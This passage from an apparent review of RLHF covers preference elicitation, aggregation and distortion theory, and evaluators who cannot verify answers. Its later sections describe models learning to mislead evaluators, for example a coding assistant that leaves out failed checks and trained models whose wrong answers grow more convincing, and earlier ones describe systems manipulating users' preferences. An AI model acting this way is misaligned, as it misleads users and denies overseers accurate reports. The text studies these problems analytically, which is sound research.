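The second experiment asked nine people whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone. Prediction accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, but with so few participants, the confidence interval for this 12-point gain is wide, from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from each person was more accurate, at 79%, although the reflective system needed only six examples per person. In the apple game, the same kind of network reached only 59%.

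In interviews after the first experiment, many participants said that their definition of respect had developed, sometimes because of the model's suggestions. Seven of the 21 went back to reconsider the initial examples. In the second experiment, only one of nine did so, and some participants said that their rules had stayed the same. Blair and colleagues infer that reflection can help people communicate their preferences even when their views don't change.

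That is plausible, but the accuracy figures cannot separate the two effects. According to the 2024 paper, the baseline used only what participants had said before reflecting, but it had to predict labels they gave afterwards. If someone changed their view during the conversation, the baseline would do badly even if it had captured their old view perfectly. The full system also had more information about each person. To separate the effects, researchers would need labels from before and after the conversation, and a comparison group that spent the same time explaining examples without any suggestions.

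### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked a representative sample of 500 Americans to compare values instead of answers, using three deliberately divisive prompts. The interviews about abortion advice that Edelman and colleagues use as an example were part of this experiment.

A chatbot interviewed each participant to find which of their criteria for making choices mattered to them as more than a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the intimacy counts as a value. The chatbot wrote the result of each interview on a "values card".

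On abortion, one criterion from the interviews was whether the model encourages the girl to make her own choice without pushing another agenda. Another was whether it helps her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The first fits a "pro-choice" position and the second fits respect for religious authority, but an assistant could easily do both.

Participants then compared pairs of values and said which was wiser for the situation in the prompt. Each judgement linked one value to the one judged wiser, and Klingefjord and colleagues call the resulting network a moral graph. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled those people as experts.

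About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. That is a lot of agreement about a procedure for such divisive subjects, but participants could accept the procedure and still disagree about what to tell the girl. Many also said that they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Like approval of a shop assistant, approval of an interview may change once people see what follows from it. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so participants could not judge such a model's answers.

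### Whether evaluators stand by their choices

A developer cannot learn from these studies what share of ordinary preference data evaluators would later take back. The most direct test would be to show evaluators the same pairs of answers again after days or weeks, some with extra information and some without, and count how many choices they reverse, but none of these experiments did this. The shopping study comes closest, because people rated the same conversation twice, but they didn't compare answers, and they learned the outcome between the two ratings. Blair and colleagues asked about changes of mind only in interviews.

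Indirect evidence from psychology suggests that some of these judgments would change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. People's stated preferences also vary with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

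Even if evaluators make the same choice again later, this does not show that the choice reflects their values or that the answer they chose is true. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak, so an evaluator might repeat a choice partly because they made it before. An evaluator might also like a flattering answer just as much a month later without having checked any facts.

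### Preferences that the system changes

In the cases so far, the system had no reason to change the preferences of the person who later judged it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where it does. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the instruction would have been horrified. Asking Alice to judge in hindsight does not help, because by then she knows the outcome and approves of it.

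Carroll and colleagues model a person's preferences as something an AI system's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same action can score well under one and badly under another. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores each showing at −100 with his original preferences and at +100 once converted. Suppose the system acts ten times, and that doing nothing scores 0 while Bob has his original preferences.

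| What the system does | Total by Bob's original preferences | Total by his preferences at each step | Total by the preferences he ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows conspiracy theories | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |
| Never shows them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, Bob dislikes the first showing and enjoys the other nine, so a system that maximised this total would convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to maximising it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

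Always using the original preferences would protect Bob, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and never help him give them up. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who has unhealthy patterns of thought and uses a therapy chatbot. If developers train the chatbot on what Charlie approves of today, it may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

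Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve. Every rule either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. One rule accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have, so inaction always passes. This guards against undesirable influence, but it would also stop a tutor from getting a reluctant pupil to love mathematics if the lessons were worse than inaction by the pupil's present preferences.

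A reader cannot tell the tutor's case from Bob's by the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should take priority.

In ordinary RLHF, the danger that a model will change the people who judge it depends on who gives the feedback. The model has little chance to change a paid evaluator who compares two answers and moves on. The danger is greater when developers train a companion or adviser on feedback from people who use it every day.

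### Testing the "reflective endorsement" condition

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences and propose limits on how they do it. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that a person can look back on what happened without wishing it had gone differently. In symbols:

D(τ, θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the developers will tolerate. D is high if the person, judging by those final preferences, would have preferred a readily available alternative.

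This helps when people regret an impulsive choice, but it does not protect Bob. After ten showings he is a conspiracy theorist and is glad of every showing, so D is zero and the policy passes, however small ε is. The policy of never showing him conspiracy theories also passes, because Bob keeps his original preferences and is glad that the system didn't show them to him.

The condition can also rule out help that someone sincerely wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. Judged by his final preferences, the assistant should not have helped, but it is far from obvious that those preferences should overrule his lifelong ambition.

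Kanwal and Tran add a second condition, bounded influence, which limits how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline policy. If Bob's original state is 0, his converted state is 1 and the baseline is to leave him alone, his preferences are 1 away from the baseline after each of the ten showings. The total is 10, so any limit below 10 rules the policy out. But a pupil who comes to love mathematics after the first of ten lessons also moves a total of 10 against the same baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, which would allow the pupil to change. The developer then has to decide in advance which situations call for a tutor as the baseline and which for leaving people alone.

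A third condition is that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out the conspiracy theories if they are false, but it would allow an assistant to calm Alice by changing the subject whenever she mentioned her health, as long as it told her nothing untrue.

Together, these conditions require much more than reflective endorsement alone. Kanwal and Tran sketch them without testing them in an experiment, and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. They say that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes in a person count as improvements. In Alice's case, a developer would still have to decide whether her original instruction outranks her later contentment.

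## How many people's preferences become one reward

Developers pool comparisons from many people, though most of the examples so far have had only one evaluator. The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about who chose between them, so it has to give each answer a single score even when the evaluators want different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the evaluator is or which instructions they followed. It gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF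 teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for the majority, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose that evaluators compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, that there is no limit on the number of comparisons, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Training can no longer improve the scores when, for every answer a, the average win rate that they predict equals the one in the data:

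average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a over b)

An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against each opponent, so its predicted average win rate is higher. The predicted and actual averages match, so its actual average win rate is higher too. The reward model therefore ranks answers by average win rate, whatever mixture of people made the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this and show that the ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter places below them.

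The Borda count can favour an answer over one that most people prefer. In this example, users always choose the answer they value more:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of users | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Most users prefer X to Y, and X is worth over four times as much to the average user. Y still gets the highest score because it always beats Z, which gives it the best average win rate.

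Y scores highest only because the comparisons include Z, which Y beats. The reward model would score X highest if Z were left out, or if Z appeared in the comparisons less than half as often as each of the other answers. Whose preferences prevail therefore depends partly on which answers the developers happened to collect.

The rule also lets people get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate would fall to 40% and X would come first. Paid evaluators with no stake in the model have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

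When people choose consistently, the Borda count reflects how many other answers each answer beats in each person's ranking, but not by how much. In the Pell Grant case, the mild preference of a large majority outweighs the urgent need of a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that discounting strong preferences can be useful, because catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be quite dangerous.

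They also prove that preference training ranks answers by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Random slips meet these conditions, but a division between rich and poor students does not, because it affects some answers much more than others. They further prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

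### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average value a training method can lose. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

P(A over B) = σ(κ × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here κ is the choice sharpness, which is the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues then define the distortion as a ratio:

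distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

A method's distortion measures how far its result falls short of the best possible one for users, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that users get everything they could have had, and a distortion of 2 means that they get half.

Suppose 55% of users value answer A at 0.3 and answer B at 0, while the other 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. A's average utility is 0.165 and B's is 0.45, so a model that always gives the same answer should give B.

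| κ | The 55% choose A | The 45% choose B | A wins overall | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 73% | 44% | B |
| 5 | 82% | 99% | 45% | B |
| 10 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 52% | A |
| 20 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 55% | A |

At κ = 1, the users who care less also choose less consistently, so the win rate partly reflects how much people care. At κ = 20, both groups nearly always choose their favourite, so the win rate reflects little more than how many people prefer each option. The ranking flips at about κ = 7.7. Above that value, strong optimisation would make the model give A almost every time, for a distortion of 0.45 / 0.165, or about 2.7.

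More reliable choices make it easier to learn the right ranking from one evaluator, but they can make it harder in a divided population, because the inconsistency in each evaluator's choices was the only sign of how strongly that person felt.

### A loss that better algorithms cannot remove

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

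(κ / 2) × (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ))

For large κ, this is about κ/2. It arises because the logistic function is steepest where two utilities are equal and flattens as the gap between them grows. A small preference therefore changes the win rate more, relative to its size, than a large one does.

The proof uses a population in which these effects cancel. Suppose κ = 20 and 9.1% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Users then split almost exactly 50 to 50 on every pair of answers, and a small adjustment makes the split exact. The special answer's average utility is about 0.091, ten times that of any other, but the comparisons give no information about which answer it is. More data cannot help, and with many answers a guess will almost certainly miss the special one.

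The condition of one comparison per user matters because, with several comparisons from the same person, a method could detect that a few people always choose the same answer. For that case, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound only for methods, including RLHF, that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other by majority vote. A method that used the patterns in each person's choices might do better, but standard datasets would have to record who made each choice.

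Gölz and colleagues consider a user who picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. This implies that κ is about 4.6 and the unavoidable distortion about 2.3, so in the worst case users would get 43% of the best achievable average. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

### How RLHF can do much worse

RLHF does not reach this limit. When the trained model can move any distance from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is between about κ and about κ²/4 for large κ. If training keeps the model within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with κ.

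This can happen, for example, with κ = 10 and three answers, here called favourite, passable and niche. Nearly all users value the favourite at 1, the passable answer at 0.1 and the niche answer at 0. One user in 5,000 values the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. The reference model hardly ever writes the favourite, so a model that stays close to the reference model can effectively choose only between the other two. The passable answer has an average utility of about 0.1, and the niche answer 0.0002.

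Suppose, however, that nearly every comparison includes the favourite, which nearly always wins. The niche answer beats it about 0.025% of the time, because a few people love the niche answer, and the passable answer beats it about 0.022% of the time. Users would choose the passable answer over the niche one 73% of the time, but they hardly ever see that pair. A single set of scores cannot fit all three win rates, so training fits the common pairs and scores the niche answer above the passable one. The trained model then writes the niche answer, and average utility is about 500 times lower than it could be.

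This example is extreme because it works only if the favourite appears in the comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the loss has no upper limit, whatever κ is, if developers pair answers unfavourably instead of drawing the two independently. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference model writes. The paper studies RLHF with a cap on how extreme the scores can be. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to κ × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the data to its probability under the reference model. If the two match, the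 distortion is proportional to κ, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

This is a strong reply to the claim that disagreement alone makes RLHF fail badly. It also gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of the reference model's own answers, since running DPO on a public dataset of other models' answers gives less protection. The unavoidable loss remains even when the data matches the reference model perfectly.

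The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. The site fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be about κ times less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. They also worry that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, since the ranking depends on which models are compared.

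### Training a model to win against every rival

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which estimates how often people prefer one answer to another instead of giving each answer a single score. It then treats training as a game between two models, each rewarded for writing answers that people prefer to the other's. Both models must stay near the reference model. At the game's equilibrium, the trained model wins at least half the time against any other model that meets this constraint. If most people prefer answer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X, the solution is a random mixture of the three.

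Gölz and colleagues prove that the Nash method's distortion never exceeds about κ/2, the worst-case level that no method can avoid. The Nash model wins at least half the time against any rival, including the model with the highest average utility, and the shape of the logistic function then limits how much lower the Nash model's average utility can be. The proof for RLHF without a KL limit has to use this step twice, which squares the bound, because it compares two answers by how often each beats all the others.

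| Method | Worst-case distortion with no KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about κ and κ²/4 | At least exponential in κ, and unbounded for some ways of pairing answers |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about κ/2 | At least about κ/2 |

These figures are for large κ. The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any reference model and any KL limit, even when developers pair answers unfavourably.

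In the table with X, Y and Z, Nash learning would choose X, the best answer for the average user, where RLHF chooses Y. But in the example with two groups and κ = 20, it would choose A, as RLHF does, because A wins 55% of the time. Nash learning removes the dependence on weaker answers such as Z, but it cannot recover how strongly people prefer an answer, because the choices never contained that information. Gölz and colleagues' results are purely theoretical and cover one prompt at a time, so they do not show how well either method generalises to new prompts.

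### Tests that need only rankings

Distortion depends on utilities, which nobody can observe. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, offers tests that use only each person's ranking. Under the mildest, the Pareto test, an answer that everyone prefers to another should also be above it in the group ranking.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard reward learning can fail even this test. The paper assumes that a reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and that every evaluator's preferences take the same form.

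Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Six in ten evaluators give detail a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of 1. The other four dislike both and give each a weight of −1. Answer A has one more unit of detail than answer B and two fewer units of warmth. The first group scores A 3 − 2 = 1 point higher than B, and the second group scores A −1 + 2 = 1 point higher, so everyone prefers A.

Suppose 60% of evaluators choose the more detailed answer, 60% choose the warmer one, and most comparisons are between answers that differ in only one feature. The reward model then gives each feature a weight of about 0.4 and scores the answer that everyone prefers about 0.4 points lower than the alternative. The problem disappears in this example if evaluators compare pairs like this directly at least four times for every 100 comparisons of each of the other kinds.

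Ge and colleagues find that a broad family of loss functions has the same failure. These loss functions also fail a majority test, which requires a method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is possible. Ge and colleagues design a rule that passes both tests. Their assumption simplifies real reward models, which typically compute the score as a weighted sum in the last layer but also learn the features in that sum.

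The same problem can arise with written principles. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) report in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that Hollender and Kraiczy show a reward model of this kind can give a higher score to an answer that is worse in every respect the developers care about.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is more general. It covers any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. If the rule ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and ranks each pair using only people's rankings of that pair, it must always follow one person's ranking. Standard reward learning doesn't follow one person, so it must break another condition. It breaks at least the condition about pairs, because Z affects how X ranks against Y. Dutt and colleagues report that Qiu has proved similar impossibility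 results in alignment for rules that use only a finite sample of preferences.

Preferences can still be combined despite Arrow's theorem, which assumes that a rule receives only rankings and must always return a complete ranking. How often people choose one answer over another can give some information about how strongly they prefer it, and an assistant needs a good answer, or a mixture of good answers, more than a ranking of all of them. A developer can also decide that unanimity matters more than keeping the ranking of X and Y independent of Z. But then the choice of which answers evaluators compare can affect the result, so somebody has to take responsibility for that choice.

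### What people say when they can explain

The theory takes each person's preference between two answers as given. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what people ask for in their own words, using PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an AI system how to behave. One researcher recorded which values each response mentioned, with checks by a second researcher and a language model.

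Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people who explained what they meant by truth had different ideas. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, or peer-reviewed findings. A few wanted facts that are unpopular or that "political correctness" might suppress. On a contested medical question, an evaluator from each of these groups could choose a different answer and give truthfulness as the reason. A reward model would learn which answer was chosen more often, but not that the evaluators disagreed about what makes an answer truthful.

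Respondents disagreed openly on other subjects. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some asked for warmth and emotional support, while others found a human manner "very creepy". Guardrails, the restrictions meant to prevent harmful answers, came up in 11% of responses. Of those, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. Opponents often saw guardrails as censorship.

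People also attached conditions to their requests, such as no aggressive language unless the user asks for it. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn this condition from binary comparisons if the data include prompts that ask for aggressive language and prompts that don't. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore go too far in arguing that binary comparisons cannot capture such conditions. However, the model cannot learn conditions that depend on something missing from the prompt, such as whether the user is a child.

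The study has other limits. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who spent little time on the question, so a value they left out may still matter to them. The two human researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify the responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did not train a reward model, so they show what people disagree about but not how much of that disagreement a particular system loses.

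### Reward distributions and personal models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. The model estimates either the average and spread of the scores or the probability of each of several score levels. A wide spread suggests that hidden context is affecting the choices.

They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpful answers and half reward harmless ones, with no labels to show the reward model which were which. In the version that gives each answer's score an average and a spread, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful half alone and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for the two together. The lower figure for the combined data showed that it mixed different standards.

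The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 32%, but this fell to 13% when it rated each answer by the bottom 1% of its possible scores. With this rule, it correctly predicted which answer people found more helpful 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. The reduction in harmful choices therefore depended on avoiding answers that score very badly under some standard. That is sensible for dangerous instructions, but on other subjects it could give a small minority a veto.

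Developers could also tailor answers to different groups or individuals. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that group people by their choices and learn a reward model for each group, and others that infer an individual user's preferences from a few examples. In the example with A and B, a model that gave each group its favourite would achieve an average utility of 0.615, compared with 0.45 for the best single answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies consider personalisation, and 12% of the respondents asked for some form of it.

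Personalisation works well for tone, length and humour. It cannot settle disagreements about guardrails, because an answer that helps one user build a weapon affects other people. Personalisation can also conflict with truthfulness. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. A model trained to satisfy that user would learn to tell them something false. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a proposal by Kirk and colleagues for "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adjust a model as long as it respects shared rules, but people would still have to agree on those rules.

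### Whether average utility is the right aim

Distortion treats the highest average utility as the ideal, but other aims are possible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses several of them in one framework, including limits on harm and rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. One such rule picks a person at random and follows their choice. In the example with A and B, the options compare as follows:

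| Rule | How often the model gives A | Utility for the 55% | Utility for the 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Maximise the average | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Follow a random user | 55% | 0.165 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Do the best for the worse-off group | 77% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Maximising the average leaves most users with nothing. Someone might accept this if the 45% who benefit were students who needed to know about financial aid, but reject it if they just had strong preferences.

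Averaging also requires comparing one person's utility with another's. If each group's favourite counted as 1, because everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, A would average 0.55 and B 0.45, so the majority's choice would be best. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same choice sharpness. If that is false, a careless evaluator's strong preferences count for less than they should.

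Gölz and colleagues defend average utility as necessary, but not sufficient, for aligning a model with a varied population. Someone who puts the worse-off group first would deny even that it is necessary, because they would accept an average of 0.23 instead of 0.45 so that neither group ends up with nothing.

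## What happens when evaluators cannot check the answer

Preference training rewards answers that evaluators approve of, so it rewards truth only as far as evaluators can tell true answers from false ones. Pooling more people's choices does not help when none of them can tell whether an answer is true.

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and evaluators approve a share a of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The average approval is then:

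approval = p × a + (1 − p) × f

A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose it is right half the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then 65%, and a 10-point increase in either its accuracy or the approval rate for wrong answers adds 5 points. On a subject that is harder to check, evaluators might already approve 70% of wrong answers. Ten more points of accuracy would then add only 2 points, while ten more points of approval for wrong answers would still add 5. If evaluators approve right and wrong answers equally often, being right more often does not raise approval.

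Evaluators recognise many falsehoods, and training can remove those. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The problem is the errors that evaluators miss.

### Rewarding what looks best

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened. This is common with assistants that search the web or run commands, because much of their work takes place out of the user's sight. In the analysis, an evaluator sees something, such as a log or a final message, and forms a belief about what might have happened. The apparent value of the work is its average value under that belief:

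apparent value = sum over possible events of (evaluator's probability for the event × value of the event)

The evaluator then chooses between two pieces of work by the usual logistic formula, with apparent values in place of true ones. If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent values, up to a constant, and so favours the model whose work looks best.

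Suppose a coding assistant writes a program and runs a check, which fails. A working program is worth 1. A broken program is worth 0.2 if the assistant reports the failure, because the user can then fix it, and 0 if the assistant omits it. Evaluators who see no mention of a check assume the program has an 80% chance of working, so a response that omits the failure appears to be worth 0.8.

With a choice sharpness of 1, evaluators prefer the response that omits a failure 65% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.6 points higher than the one that reports it. If the reference model reports 90% of failures, optimal training with β = 0.1 produces a model that omits 98% of them. The evaluators reasoned sensibly from what they could see, and collecting more of their choices would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong difference in scores.

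A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose the check passes, and the assistant can either say nothing about it or print a long log that proves the program works but wastes the user's time. An evaluator who sees no log believes the program has only a 30% chance of working.

| Situation | What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check fails, trusting evaluator | Reports the failure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
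| Check fails, trusting evaluator | Leaves it out | 0 | 0.8 |
| Check passes, suspicious evaluator | Says nothing about it | 1 | 0.3 |
| Check passes, suspicious evaluator | Prints a long log | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In both situations, RLHF favours the action that is worth less. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a model looks better than the truly best model and makes evaluators overestimate its work more. They call it "overjustification" when a model performs worse than the truly best one and makes evaluators underestimate its work less. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. "Deceptive" describes the effect on evaluators' beliefs and does not imply intent on the model's part.

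They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the model that looks best is not the best model. For any model, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The model that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best model, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

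The theorem does not apply if the same model is best by both standards, which is more likely when evaluators are well informed. Evaluators can also learn to be suspicious. In the failed-check example, leaving out the failure no longer helps the model once evaluators think an unmentioned check has less than a 20% chance of having passed. But that much suspicion would encourage long logs when the check passes. Lang and colleagues show that the apparent and true averages are equal if evaluators know exactly how the model behaves and reason perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic. Their analysis extends to DPO, which learns from the same choices.

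Developers who knew what evaluators believed could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this in small simulations of software installation, in which an assistant could suppress error messages or print long logs. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four cases. A version that used the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs chose the best action in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had set it to suppress errors, so the evaluator's choices could not show how much they valued each outcome. With real people, developers would also have to estimate the beliefs, which vary from person to person.

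### An experiment on misleading answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes the best-known experiment on this problem with human evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, much too long to read in that time. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

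For the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

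| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved on either task. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from its wrong answers becoming more convincing. Before RLHF, evaluators were only slightly better than chance at judging answers about the passages, and after RLHF with the reward model trained for that task, they were worse than chance.

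Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had made less effort. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the answers had changed. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one option and then the other. Afterwards, it invented plausible statistics and argued consistently. The programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and wrong ones could pass every test that the evaluator wrote. In one case, a program from after training passed 27% of the full set of tests and one from before passed 58%, but only the first got past the evaluator.

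Rewarding real correctness instead improved accuracy, and the model's errors misled people much less often. This supports the explanation that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), object that mistakes in the set-up made it nearly impossible for the model to learn to answer correctly. On the question-answering task, both reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but never the passage. The model in training was given only the first part of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the question.

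In the rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could not work out the correct answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the trained model could earn more reward only by writing better arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen while the reward rose. That did not happen here, so missing text alone does not explain the original result.

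Wen, the first author of the original paper, replied that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

The criticism substantially weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF taught the question-answering model to mislead people. The experiment is better understood as an extreme case in which the reward could not depend on truth. The result is still informative, because the model's arguments fooled people who had the passage in front of them. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of those problems were also cut short and the length limit on answers may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.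 They accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Evaluators can miss errors even when a model has not been trained against their judgement. An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), varied how confident answers sounded. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Paid evaluators marked factual errors and were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

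| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to evaluators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
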